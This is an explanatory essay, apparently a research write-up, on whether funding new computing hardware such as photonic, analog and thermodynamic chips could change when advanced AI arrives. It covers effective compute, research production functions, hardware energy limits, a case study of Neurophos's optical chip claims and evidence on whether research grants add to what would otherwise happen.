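# Can funding choices in new computing paradigms change when advanced AI arrives?

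## What the question means and what drives AI progress

A computing paradigm is a basic way of carrying out computation. Most AI systems today use the same hardware paradigm, digital silicon chips that represent numbers as ones and zeros, and the same software paradigm, training large neural networks on large amounts of data. Governments, companies, investors and charities also pay for work on alternatives, such as chips that compute with light, analog circuits, and learning methods unlike the current ones. Some people favour this spending because it could make AI cheaper. Others fear that it could bring powerful AI before societies are ready. Both views assume that funding can change when advanced AI arrives, but there are several reasons to question that assumption.

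### A difference between two dates

The effect of a funding decision on timing is the date AI reaches a milestone (a stated level of capability) if the funder pays, minus the date it reaches that milestone if the funder does not. A result of minus two years means the money brought the milestone forward by two years. The result may be zero, because another funder would have paid for the same work or because nobody used what it produced. Only one of the two scenarios happens, so the date in the other has to be estimated with a model. Both dates are uncertain, so a careful forecast gives a shift in a range of probable dates.

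*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes a comparison of this form. It measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, and runs one model on two paths of spending on computation. If spending follows its past trend, AI is projected to complete one-month software tasks at 50% reliability in 2029. If spending follows OpenAI's own projections, under which growth slows from about 2028, the projected date is 2033. The four-year gap matters more than either date, because the data behind both dates end in 2025 and the researchers call the scenario primarily illustrative.

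A lasting change in the rate of progress moves a milestone much further than a one-off gain or loss. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, estimates both effects. If time horizons took twice as long to double, AI would reach the one-month milestone 4.8 years later. If every system's time horizon were half as long but the doubling time stayed the same, the delay would be only 0.6 years, which is one doubling time on the 2019–2025 trend. On a faster trend, the same one-off loss would cause a shorter delay. A one-off gain from funding shifts the date by years only if it is worth many doublings.

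### New paradigms, advanced AI and intelligence explosions

A new computing paradigm changes the physical means of computing, for example by using light instead of electrical switching or by representing a number as a continuous voltage. A faster digital chip is not a new paradigm, but it is a formidable competitor to one. *Chip performance per dollar*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compares two processors by Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost at its launch in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or 37 times as much per dollar. That is a gain of 49% a year over the nine years to 2025, achieved without a new paradigm.

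The standard example of a paradigm change in software is the move from LSTMs, neural networks that process text one word at a time, to Transformers, which process many words at once. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, count new AI paradigms among software advances, along with better data, code and training methods. They note that developers can use improved software in further research almost immediately, while improved hardware typically requires manufacturing and construction cycles that last years.

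No agreed threshold marks the arrival of advanced AI. Completing one-month software tasks is a fairly modest milestone. A more demanding one is R&D automatability, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* as AI's ability to make technological improvements on its own that at least equal those of human researchers, at equal cost. "Advanced AI" here means systems at or near that level. The choice of milestone affects the answer because a slow programme can only influence late events. Chan and colleagues report that some tentative extrapolations show AI automating months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. If those are right, a hardware programme that ships its first product in the 2030s cannot change the date of that milestone, though it may affect later ones.

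Funding could also change what happens after such a milestone. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up the research that improves AI, so that progress accelerates. Chan and colleagues use the term for an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for the mathematical case where capabilities go to infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the weaker case where progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. Under Chan and colleagues' definition, an explosion can be faster or slower, so funding could affect its speed as well as its start.

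### Three factors that multiply

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training, testing or running AI systems, counted in arithmetic operations. A developer's compute depends on how much money it spends and on price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys. A third factor, algorithmic efficiency, determines how much capability the developer gets from that compute. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If better methods and data let a developer match last year's model with a third of the training compute, efficiency has tripled.

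Multiplying the three gives effective compute:

effective compute = money spent × price-performance × algorithmic efficiency

METR, which measures AI capabilities, gave forecasters the example of a later model that used twice the compute, with algorithms that needed half as much compute for the same performance. In that example, the later model therefore represents a fourfold increase.

Recent growth rates show how much each factor contributes. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026, reports that the cost of training the leading models grows about 3.5-fold a year and that performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold yearly growth in training compute, close to the fivefold growth the dashboard reports since 2020, although the periods differ. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that better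 algorithms halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain a year. The starting values in the table are round numbers for an imaginary developer.

| | First year | Second year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money spent | $100 million | $350 million | 3.5× |
| Operations per dollar | 1.0 × 10^18 | 1.49 × 10^18 | 1.49× |
| Compute (operations) | 1.0 × 10^26 | 5.2 × 10^26 | 5.2× |
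| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 | 3 | 3× |
| Effective compute | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 15.6× |

A 15.6-fold increase is about four doublings. Higher spending accounts for 1.8 of them, better algorithms for 1.6, and better price-performance for only 0.6. New hardware affects price-performance, the factor that currently contributes least, so price-performance would have to improve much faster than usual to change the total much.

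The algorithmic figure is the least certain of the three. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates whose error bars run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. If the figure is tenfold, price-performance would supply only a tenth of the yearly doublings.

Price-performance is easier to measure, but it improves unevenly. Epoch AI measures it by dividing the combined peak performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them. It grew by 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as a new generation of Nvidia chips replaced the previous one. It depends on profit margins as well as engineering. In these data, Google's in-house TPU v6e delivers about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because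 Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners for the TPU but what customers pay for the GB300, which includes Nvidia's margin.

The factors also influence one another. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* argues that better algorithms can attract more money by making training more rewarding. Some algorithms also gain more from scale than others. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI describes, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 operations of training and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Cheaper compute would then raise measured algorithmic efficiency even without new ideas, by allowing larger training runs. Multiplying three separate growth rates is a reasonable first approximation, but it is unreliable when one of them changes sharply.

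### From research money to progress

Price-performance and algorithmic efficiency rise largely because people do research. Economists describe this with a research production function, an equation that gives the rate of progress from the research inputs and the progress already made. The usual form goes back to the economist Charles Jones in 1995:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × R^λ

A is the level of the technology, for instance algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. R is the research input, which can be researchers, money, compute for experiments, or a mix of these. The exponent λ determines how quickly returns to extra input diminish at any one time. Doubling the input doubles progress when λ is 1 but adds less when λ is smaller, because teams duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is above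 zero, constant research effort produces a falling percentage growth rate.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 3/4 and β = 2.4 for the economy as a whole. With these values, doubling research input raises the pace of progress by 68%, and research input has to grow about ninefold for every doubling of the technology level to keep percentage growth steady. The long-run outcome depends on the ratio λ/β, which Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) use in *Estimating Idea Production* as their measure of the returns to research. Software looks much more favourable. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes a ratio of about 1.25 for software from their estimates, so input has to grow only 1.7-fold per doubling.

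The equation implies that the lead from a single grant shrinks over time. The extra money raises A early, but a higher A makes the next ideas harder to find, so progress is then slower than it would have been without the grant. With the default values in *GATE*, where a research budget of about $5 billion makes software efficiency grow 70% a year, half of a small lead disappears in about three years. Whitfill and colleagues assume that research input grows much faster, and in their model the lead shrinks over months. Even a permanent 10% increase in research input eventually produces a fixed lead of about 13% when λ/β is 1.25, because progress stays faster only if the input keeps growing faster.

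Such numbers are uncertain. Erdil and colleagues found that researchers often cannot say what R should include, and that the data often fail to rule out λ = 0, which would mean that extra input has no effect. They quote the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who wanted to study the falling price of light but gave up because generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed and nobody could assemble a matching series of research effort. New computing paradigms pose the same difficulty. They also tend to bring sudden improvements, which a smooth equation does not capture. For example, the efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, jumped in 2020 when its developers introduced neural networks. The production function is therefore more useful for estimating the effect of a steady increase in funding than for predicting whether a particular investment will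 succeed.

### Who pays, and how much

Governments mostly pay for early research whose commercial value is uncertain. Chip and AI firms pay for development close to their products, and for the machines. Venture investors back start-ups, hoping to sell their shares at a profit. Philanthropies make smaller grants, sometimes to change which technologies come first.

Large technology firms have far bigger budgets than public programmes for new computing hardware. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tallied the 2026 capital-spending plans of four firms at the end of October: about $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Alphabet, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta, or $720–740 billion together. Public programmes such as Scaling Compute, at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), run to tens of millions, and the four firms together would spend $50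 million in about 36 minutes on average.

Most capital spending pays for more copies of existing designs and the buildings to house them. Alphabet said that about 65% of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment. Research, however, can change what every later dollar buys. If the whole $730 billion went to compute, which it does not, a 1% gain in price-performance would be worth $7.3 billion a year, and even a one-in-a-hundred chance of such a gain would be worth $73 million.

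Price-performance may also matter more as budgets tighten. Quarterly free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, has turned negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. The firms still expect to spend more in 2027, but training budgets cannot grow 3.5-fold a year indefinitely, and when that growth slows, more of the progress will have to come from the other two factors. Supply also limits spending. Microsoft cut its spending plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered late. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief said demand still exceeded supply.

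A small research budget can therefore matter, provided that its effect survives several steps. The money must first produce results that would otherwise have come later or not at all. In hardware, those results must then lead to machines that data-centre owners buy in large numbers, and the cheaper computation must make AI more capable sooner than existing trends would have. If half the effect is lost at each of these three steps, an eighth of it remains. A new approach to software doesn't need to be manufactured, but it must still be shown to work at scale. Capable AI may then contribute to research and enlarge whatever gain is left. The same steps apply to a funder who wants to slow hardware down or get protective technologies built before dangerous ones.

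## New kinds of computing hardware: what they could save and where the savings are lost

Digital chips already improve in price-performance by 49% a year, so a new kind of hardware has to save a great deal across the whole machine to beat that pace. Several candidates promise hundredfold savings on particular operations. The overall saving depends on how much of an AI computer's energy and money goes to those operations, and much of the energy goes into moving data.

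### Where a digital chip's energy goes

Running a neural network consists mostly of matrix multiplication, in which the chip multiplies a list of input numbers by a table of stored numbers, called weights, and adds up the products. The arithmetic uses far less energy than fetching the numbers from main memory. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts one 16-bit operation at about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules). Reading a single bit from main memory takes about 5,000 femtojoules, so fetching a 16-bit number takes about 80,000, more than 500 times the energy of the operation that uses it.

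Most of that energy goes into wires. To send a bit, a chip charges a wire and then drains it, and a longer wire takes more charge. Engineers have cut the energy each transistor uses by making transistors smaller, but a centimetre of wire on a chip still holds about as much charge at a given voltage as it did in 2007. Modern chips contain kilometres of wire.

Chips reduce the cost by using each number many times once they have fetched it. Bowen, Regev and colleagues (2023), in *Analog, In-memory Compute Architectures for Artificial Intelligence*, write the energy per operation as

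e = e_m/a + e_op

where e_m is the energy of one memory access, e_op is the energy of the arithmetic, and a is the number of operations per memory access. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes 2 billion operations on 3 million numbers, so a is about 667. With the energies above, memory adds 120 femtojoules to the 150 for arithmetic. Multiplying one such matrix by a single list of 1,000 numbers uses each weight only once. Then a is about 2, and memory costs 40,000 femtojoules per operation.

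Language models do both kinds of work. When a model reads a prompt, a stage called prefill, it processes many words together and reuses its weights across them. When it writes a reply for one user, it has to fetch all of its weights again for every word, although operators can regain some reuse by serving many users at once. A device that only makes arithmetic more efficient would help far more with reading than with writing.

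### How far ordinary chips can still improve

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing a bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat. Ordinary chips constantly erase bits, so they cannot use less energy than this minimum, and in practice they cannot get close to it. A reliable switch needs roughly ten to a few hundred times Landauer's minimum, a 4-bit operation needs between 30 and 3,000 switches, and each switch charges at least one wire. Ho and colleagues assigned a range to each of these quantities, as well as to wire length and voltage, and combined random draws from the ranges.

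Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a leading data-centre chip at the time, at equal precision. The range within one standard deviation is about 40-fold to about 1,000-fold. The energy efficiency of graphics processors had been doubling about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 207-fold gain would take about 21 years, into the 2040s.

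Manufacturers' progress may stall well before then. In the industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite, the spacing between transistor gates shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. ARIA's *A deep dive on Scaling Compute* (2024) justifies the British programme by arguing that computing progress has begun to stall. But the physical limit is too distant to matter much for AI milestones projected for 2028 or 2033.

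### Analog computing in memory

An analog in-memory chip avoids many fetches by multiplying where the weights are stored. In the electronic version, each weight is the conductance of a tiny resistor where two wires cross in a grid. The chip applies the inputs as voltages along the rows. By Ohm's law, the current through each resistor equals voltage times conductance, which is the product the network needs. The currents in each column add up on their shared wire, so reading the column currents gives the result of the whole multiplication in one step.

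The energy saving grows with the size of the grid. Multiplying an N × N matrix by a list of N numbers takes 2N² digital operations. The grid needs N digital-to-analog conversions for the inputs and N analog-to-digital conversions for the outputs, so it replaces N digital operations for each conversion. That is 64 operations on a 64 × 64 grid and 1,024 on a 1,024 × 1,024 grid. Small grids save much less because conversions use a lot of energy. In the figures that Bowen and colleagues use, one analog-to-digital conversion takes 0.25 picojoules, slightly more than a digital multiplication and addition at 8 bits.

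All this assumes that the weights stay put. Loading a matrix takes another N² conversions, which the chip has to spread over many inputs:

e_op = e_in/M + e_load/L + e_out/N

Here e_in, e_load and e_out are the energies needed to feed in an input, set a weight and read an output. N and M are the numbers of inputs and outputs, and L is the number of input lists processed before the matrix changes. If L is 1, the middle term does not shrink as the grid gets larger. Most networks are too big for one grid, so the chip has to load their weights one part at a time.

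The method therefore suits layers with fixed weights and many inputs. It is less suited to attention, the step in which a Transformer compares each word with the others, because the model computes both matrices afresh from each text.

Bowen and colleagues estimated these savings with a model rather than measuring them. In the model, photonic chips are roughly ten times as efficient as digital in-memory processors, and a larger optical system with lenses is another ten times better. Bowen is chief executive of Neurophos, a start-up commercialising this approach, and the model looks optimistic. It predicts about 5 trillion operations per joule for a digital chip laid out like Google's TPU, while Google reported 0.3 to 2 trillion. It also assumes that the energy used by optical modulators will fall from 7 picojoules per byte to 0.5. Among electronic approaches, ARIA is funding the start-up Fractile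 to develop in-memory analog arrays, but the announcement describes plans and gives no test results.

### Computing with light

A photonic chip does the same sum with light. Modulators set the brightness or phase of a beam to represent an input. More modulators then change the light according to the weights, and a detector adds up the light that reaches it. Beams of different colours can share a channel, so one device can do several calculations at once.

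Optical computing has an advantage because optical channels, unlike electrical lines, need no charging. Once the light is on its way, the multiplication takes almost no further energy. Energy is used mainly in converting electrical signals to light and back. The speed of light contributes little, because signals in optical channels on a chip travel at 0.3 to 0.5 times the speed of light in a vacuum, about as fast as in a good electrical line (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026, *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence*).

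In April 2025, the Californian company Lightmatter published measurements of a complete photonic processor. Full systems are rare in this field. The processor combines six chips in one package, including four 128 × 128 optical arrays, and performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second on 78 watts of electrical and 1.6 watts of optical power, according to *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* (Dumé, 2025). It ran an image classifier, the language model BERT and a game-playing program. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* (2025) reports accuracy close to that of 32-bit digital systems without retraining, and shows the processors mounted in servers.

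It was also slower and less efficient than a good digital chip. Its figures work out to about 0.8 trillion operations per joule, compared with about 1.4 trillion for the H100 at 16 bits. The H100 also performs some 15 times as many operations per second. The comparison is rough because the number formats differ and the H100 figures are the manufacturer's peak values. Even so, Dumé's title is right about accuracy but not about speed or energy, at least compared with an H100. Lightmatter itself presents the processor as a look ahead and says it is now committed to connecting chips with light, which aims to make moving data more efficient and involves no analog arithmetic.

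Dumé also describes PACE, a hybrid chip from Lightelligence in Singapore with a 64 × 64 optical array. It solves a type of optimisation problem known as an Ising model in five nanoseconds, about 500 times faster than the best systems based on graphics processors. This improves response time, but solving such problems makes up little of the work of training or running a language model.

The size of photonic components is a persistent problem. The usual modulator, a Mach–Zehnder interferometer, can measure 200 by 20 micrometres, so a million of them would cover 4,000 square millimetres, nearly five times the area of an H100. The components also lose light. If each one let 98% through, 27% would remain after 64 components and about a billionth after 1,024. Stronger lasers can make up for modest losses but not for losses that large, so flat photonic arrays have tended to stay small.

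### Neuromorphic and thermodynamic hardware

Neuromorphic chips use artificial neurons that, like those in the brain, add up incoming signals and send a short pulse, or spike, only when the total passes a threshold. Inactive neurons use little energy, and memory usually sits next to the neurons that need it. This works well for sparse signals, such as those from a camera that records only changes in the scene. Most large language models are dense, with many numbers active at every step, so a neuromorphic chip would save much less energy on them unless developers redesigned the models.

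Optica, the optics society, described a 2026 experiment that combines spiking with photonics. Researchers built one chip with a 16 × 16 mesh of interferometers and another whose lasers produce the spikes, and used them for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. They trained the model in software, trained it further on the chips, and then returned to software to correct for differences between individual chips. The chips worked, but a 16 × 16 mesh is far smaller than the matrices in a language model, which have thousands of rows and columns.

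Thermodynamic computers use noise, which conventional designs try to suppress. An engineer can couple electrical oscillators so that the strengths of the couplings represent a matrix A. Heat makes the oscillators' voltages jitter, and once the circuit settles, the way the voltages vary together is proportional to the inverse of A. Measuring the jitter therefore gives the inverse, which a digital computer needs many steps to calculate. ARIA is funding Normal Computing, a start-up, to build these units. Probabilistic chips also use noise, in their case to draw random samples, which is a step in some image generators.

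Thermodynamic hardware gets its answers by averaging measurements, which limits precision. The error falls with the square root of the number of measurements, so an answer ten times as accurate takes a hundred times as many. The larger problem is that standard methods of training and running neural networks multiply matrices and seldom invert them, so the hardware would matter for AI mainly if developers adopted training methods that rely on inversion or sampling.

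### Reversible, superconducting and quantum machines

Reversible computing recovers most of the energy that a conventional gate loses as heat after charging a wire. A reversible chip does this by raising and lowering the voltage gradually, then reuses the energy in the next step. It also has to keep enough information to run each calculation backwards, so it erases almost nothing and Landauer's floor does not apply. For this reason, Ho and colleagues leave such chips out of their 207-fold estimate. Reversible logic can in principle handle any digital operation, including training at full precision.

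When a circuit charges slowly, the energy lost per operation is inversely proportional to the time taken, so halving the loss means running at half the speed and buying twice as many chips for the same output. That isn't worthwhile while chips cost much more than electricity. Ho and colleagues found in 2023 that an H100 cost about $30,000, and five years of power for it about $3,000.

Superconducting circuits carry current without resistance at very low temperatures and switch with tiny magnetic pulses. They could run ordinary digital operations, but refrigeration uses up much of the energy they save. Even a perfect refrigerator needs about 74 joules of work to remove one joule of heat from a circuit at 4 degrees above absolute zero and release it at room temperature. The circuit must therefore be at least 75 times as efficient as a room-temperature chip to break even, and real refrigerators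 need considerably more power.

Quantum computers store information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1. A quantum program makes wrong answers cancel and right ones reinforce each other, so for certain problems, such as simulating molecules, it could take exponentially fewer steps than a conventional program. Neural networks are a bad match for quantum computers because the computer would have to load billions of ordinary numbers, and each run returns only a small sample of the result. Lightmatter, which has a competing technology to sell, lists error correction, scale and the fragility of qubits as unsolved problems and adds that algorithms with a provable advantage are hard to find.

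### From a faster part to a faster machine

Analog and photonic devices have the clearest link to the operations that AI uses most, but they lose their savings at several points. Converting between analog and digital signals usually uses the most energy. Zhu and colleagues model a converter's power as proportional to 2^b × r, where b is the number of bits and r is the number of conversions per second. Each extra bit doubles the power, so going from 4 bits to 8 multiplies it by 16. The laser power needed rises in the same way, because the detector has to distinguish finer differences in brightness. *Light-Bound Transformers* (2026) describes an optical design for image recognition in which light does most of the calculation. In the version whose energy use it breaks down in detail, analog-to-digital converters still dominate the total.

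Many finished models run well with 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers, but low precision is a bigger problem during training. Training makes a huge number of tiny changes to the weights, and a change smaller than half a step on an 8-bit scale disappears in rounding. Digital systems that train at low precision often keep a more precise copy of the weights elsewhere, which an analog array cannot do by itself. Because training continually changes the weights, the system also has to reload them repeatedly.

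Researchers have partial solutions for training neural networks and computing attention on photonic hardware. MIT News reported in 2024 that researchers had trained a neural network directly on a photonic chip, with more than 96% accuracy in training tests, and suggested uses such as navigation and telecommunications. For attention, *Toward Large-Scale Photonics-Empowered AI Systems* (2026) describes a design whose modulators can change both of the matrices being multiplied within picoseconds, but which needs more fast converters. Hardware that can run models but not train them could still contribute to AI development, because developers run models at large scale to test them and to generate attempts for reinforcement learning.

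A formula known as Amdahl's law gives the effect of a better part on the whole machine:

gain = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Here f is the share of the original cost that the new device reduces, and k is the factor by which it reduces that share. If f is 0.5 and k is 100, half the cost stays the same and the other half shrinks to 0.005 of the original total, so the new total is 0.505 and the gain is about 2 times. If f is 0.9 and k is still 100, the new total is 0.109 and the gain is about 9 times.

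| Share of cost touched (f) | Gain if k = 10 | Gain if k = 100 | Gain if that share became free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If the device affects only half the cost, raising its improvement on that half from tenfold to hundredfold increases the overall gain by only about 9%. Extending the tenfold improvement to 90% of the cost nearly triples the overall gain. Research on converters, memory and software may therefore be worth more than research on a better optical core.

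For an H100, f could be about 0.2. At full speed the chip uses about 0.7 picojoules per 16-bit operation, and the general estimate suggests that arithmetic takes 0.15 picojoules of that. In-memory designs raise f because they also avoid some data movement. But they use energy in ways the digital chip doesn't, and the formula has to include that energy. If new converters use a tenth of the original energy, the gain with f = 0.9 and k = 100 falls from 9.2 to 4.8.

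The same calculation applies to money. If an H100 costs $30,000 and its electricity costs $3,000, power is about 9% of the total. A chip with the same price and speed that used a hundredth of the power would improve price-performance by only 10%. Energy savings are worth more where a data centre cannot get more electricity. They also matter more to a firm that makes its own chips, because it does not pay a seller's markup, and Ho and colleagues note that power costs are becoming comparable to manufacturing costs. In most other cases, new hardware must also do more work per dollar of chip to improve price-performance much.

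### Testing a claim: Neurophos

Neurophos, based in Austin, Texas, announced a $110 million funding round in January 2026. Gates Frontier, an investment vehicle set up by Bill Gates, led the round, and Microsoft's venture fund M12 took part. Neurophos's product is an optical processing unit, a chip that multiplies matrices with light. According to eeNews Europe, the company claims up to 100 times the performance and energy efficiency of today's leading chips.

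Neurophos addresses the size problem by building its modulators from metamaterials, which are arrays of structures smaller than the wavelength of light. It says these modulators are about 10,000 times smaller than standard photonic ones, which would allow an array of roughly 1,000 by 1,000 in about 25 square millimetres. Bowen said in an EE Times interview, reposted by Yole Group, that the chip projects light onto the array from above, so each beam meets only one modulator and does not fade as it passes a thousand others. This is a sensible answer to a known obstacle, and the scaling argument for large arrays supports it.

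The estimated gain varies by source. TechSpot reports that the first product, the Tulkas T100, has a target of 470 petaOPS (one petaOPS is a thousand trillion operations a second), about ten times the performance of Nvidia's latest Rubin processors at similar power. An analysis of the planned server, xpu.pub's *Neurophos Taps Metamaterials for AI Revolution* (2026), and a Turkish news report, DonanımHaber's *Nvidia’ya optik rakip*, give figures that imply different ratios. All three comparisons are for low-precision arithmetic.

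| Source of the figures | Neurophos | Nvidia | Gain per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechSpot | 470 petaOPS at 1–2 kW | Rubin: about a tenth of that, similar power | about 10 |
| xpu.pub | Server: 2,000 petaOPS at 10 kW | 72-chip rack: 720 petaOPS at 86 kW, chips only | about 24 |
| DonanımHaber | 235 petaOPS at 675 W | B200: 9 petaOPS at 1,000 W | about 39 |

None of these comparisons reaches 100. The Neurophos numbers also appear to be theoretical peak rates. A 1,024 × 1,024 array performs about 2.1 million operations per pass, so at the planned clock speed of 56 billion passes a second it would reach 117 petaOPS. Two arrays would reach 235 and four would reach 470.

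Keeping an array busy at that speed is difficult. Peddie's *Neurophos CIM promises super high performance at a fraction of the power* gives a target memory bandwidth of 20 terabytes a second. Writing text for one user takes about four operations per byte of 4-bit weights, so memory would allow 80 trillion operations a second, roughly one six-thousandth of the 470-petaOPS target. Changing the weights also takes time. Bowen told EE Times, before the latest funding, that the metamaterial array switches about a million times a second. At that rate, 56,000 input lists could pass through in the time one change takes. Unless the company has sped up the switching or hides the delay, it needs to reuse each matrix tens of thousands of times.

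Neurophos therefore wants to start with prefill, where reuse is high. Bowen envisions a rack of 256 Tulkas chips working beside an Nvidia rack. By Amdahl's law, if prefill made up half the cost of serving a model, a device that made prefill free would only halve the total.

The converters' energy use is also uncertain. TechSpot reports that conversion between electrical and optical signals uses most of the chip's energy. At the 0.25 picojoules per conversion that Bowen and colleagues assumed in 2023, though, reading 1,024 outputs 56 billion times a second would take only about 14 watts. A test chip is needed to find out whether converters can run that fast at that energy.

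Neurophos has so far demonstrated much less than it promises. Harold, in *Neurophos*, says the company has demonstrated key silicon for the optical core, and an M12 partner quoted in *Neurophos raises $110M for photonic chips based around metamaterial modulators* (2026) describes a working proof of concept. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports the company's claim that its prototypes already deliver up to 100 times the performance of existing AI processors. TechSpot, however, calls the performance figures theoretical and says the company is still building the chip that will test its claims about power and density. Both accounts can be right only if the hundredfold figure describes a component such as the optical core.

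A complete chip, the server and the software customers would need to run their models on it are still to come, with commercial systems planned for 2028. Xpu.pub identifies software as the hurdle that has stopped other makers of AI chips, and a faster optical core does not reduce that part of the cost.

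## Whether extra research money brings results forward

Private investors put $110 million into Neurophos's optical chip. If a government had funded the same work with a grant, Neurophos might have built the same chip on the same schedule and sold fewer shares. A grant brings a result forward only to the extent that it pays for research that would otherwise have happened later or not at all. Economists call this effect additionality.

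It is difficult to measure what research funding adds because funders choose promising projects, which often succeed without a grant. Simply comparing grant winners with losers therefore overstates the effect of the money. Better studies compare similar researchers when some received funding and others did not, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work.

### What extra money displaces and what it attracts

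Sometimes another funder would have paid for the work anyway. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a survey of her own research, the economist Sabrina Howell gives the example of American tax credits for angel investors, who put their own money into young firms. The credits raised the number of angel investments by about 18%, but Howell and her co-authors found no sign that they led to more high-tech firms or more jobs. Many of the deals would have happened without the credits, and investments by company insiders or the founder's relatives often counted as angel deals.

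Extra money may also fail to buy extra research. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, point out that if the supply of specialised engineers is fixed, government funding for more research only takes engineers away from private projects. This is a concern in computing hardware, where learning to design a fast analog-to-digital converter usually takes years. A programme that needs twenty such designers next spring will hire most of them from other chip projects. Over a decade the problem eases, because higher pay and more doctoral places bring new people into the field.

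Even when a programme adds researchers, the returns diminish. If λ, the exponent on research input, is 0.5, doubling the input speeds up progress by only 41%.

Additionality tends to be higher in neglected fields, where few other funders would step in and the same sum is a larger share of the total. Moretti and colleagues also give reasons why public money can attract private money. A government-funded laboratory can also serve private projects, making some of them profitable. Results spread to other firms in the industry. Grants also let some firms start good projects that they could not borrow enough to begin.

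### Small grants to energy companies

The clearest evidence on start-ups comes from the US Department of Energy's small-business grants. Companies enter narrow competitions, such as one on solar-powered desalination, for a first grant of up to $150,000 to test whether their idea works. Officials rank the applicants in each competition, usually about ten, without knowing how many awards there will be. A separate office then sets the number, which averages 1.7. A company just above the cutoff should therefore be much like the company just below it.

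*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014) compared firms on either side of these cutoffs. The first grant raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, and its chance of earning revenue from 52% to 63%. More than two-thirds of the effect on venture capital appeared within two years. On average, the grants helped firms attract private money rather than replacing it.

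The effect on patents is less certain. Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, reports that the first grant increased a firm's patents, weighted by citations from later patents, by about 250%. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, report that her 2017 article found an increase of 30% or more. Because these estimates are so far apart, the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

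Howell also investigated why the grants worked. Paying for prototypes explains their success better than showing investors that experts liked a company. The officials' rankings did not predict which firms would succeed, so an award gave investors little information about quality. Oscilla Power, a wave-energy company in Seattle, won a grant in May 2011 to model and test its generator and mooring lines. That November it raised $1.6 million from venture investors, which its chief executive credited to the proof-of-concept work.

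Larger grants achieved less per dollar. Winners could apply for a second grant of up to $1 million, which had no measurable effect on employment or revenue and a much smaller effect on patents per dollar than the first. Almost 40% of first-round winners did not apply, disproportionately those that had already raised venture capital. Each previous award also reduced the effect of a new one on patents by 20%.

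These results are about individual firms, but when a technology arrives depends on the whole field. A venture fund that backs a grant winner may have less money left for a company that never applied. Howell found no sign that winners harmed losing applicants, but she did not measure total investment in energy start-ups.

These results apply best to hardware that investors still avoid. Cohen et al. (2026) describe the Energy Department's grants as serving thin private markets with high technical uncertainty and long development times. New computing hardware has the same uncertainty and long development times, but the market for AI chips is no longer thin. Howell found larger effects when venture capital was scarce, so a start-up that can already raise $110 million should gain much less from a grant than a university group with an untested device.

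### Medical research and defence contracts

Grants to universities and public laboratories work less directly, because companies have to find and use the results. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, 2018) traced this process for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of medical research in the United States. Reviewers score each application, and an institute funds the best-scoring ones until its budget runs out. By chance, some research areas have more applications just above the cutoff and others have more just below it. The researchers used this chance variation to compare areas that received more money than expected with areas that received less.

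An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to 2.7 more private-sector patents, or about one for every two or three grants. This figure includes all related private patents, even those that do not cite NIH-funded work, so it already accounts for private research that the public money displaced. Half of the patents concerned diseases other than the one the grant was for.

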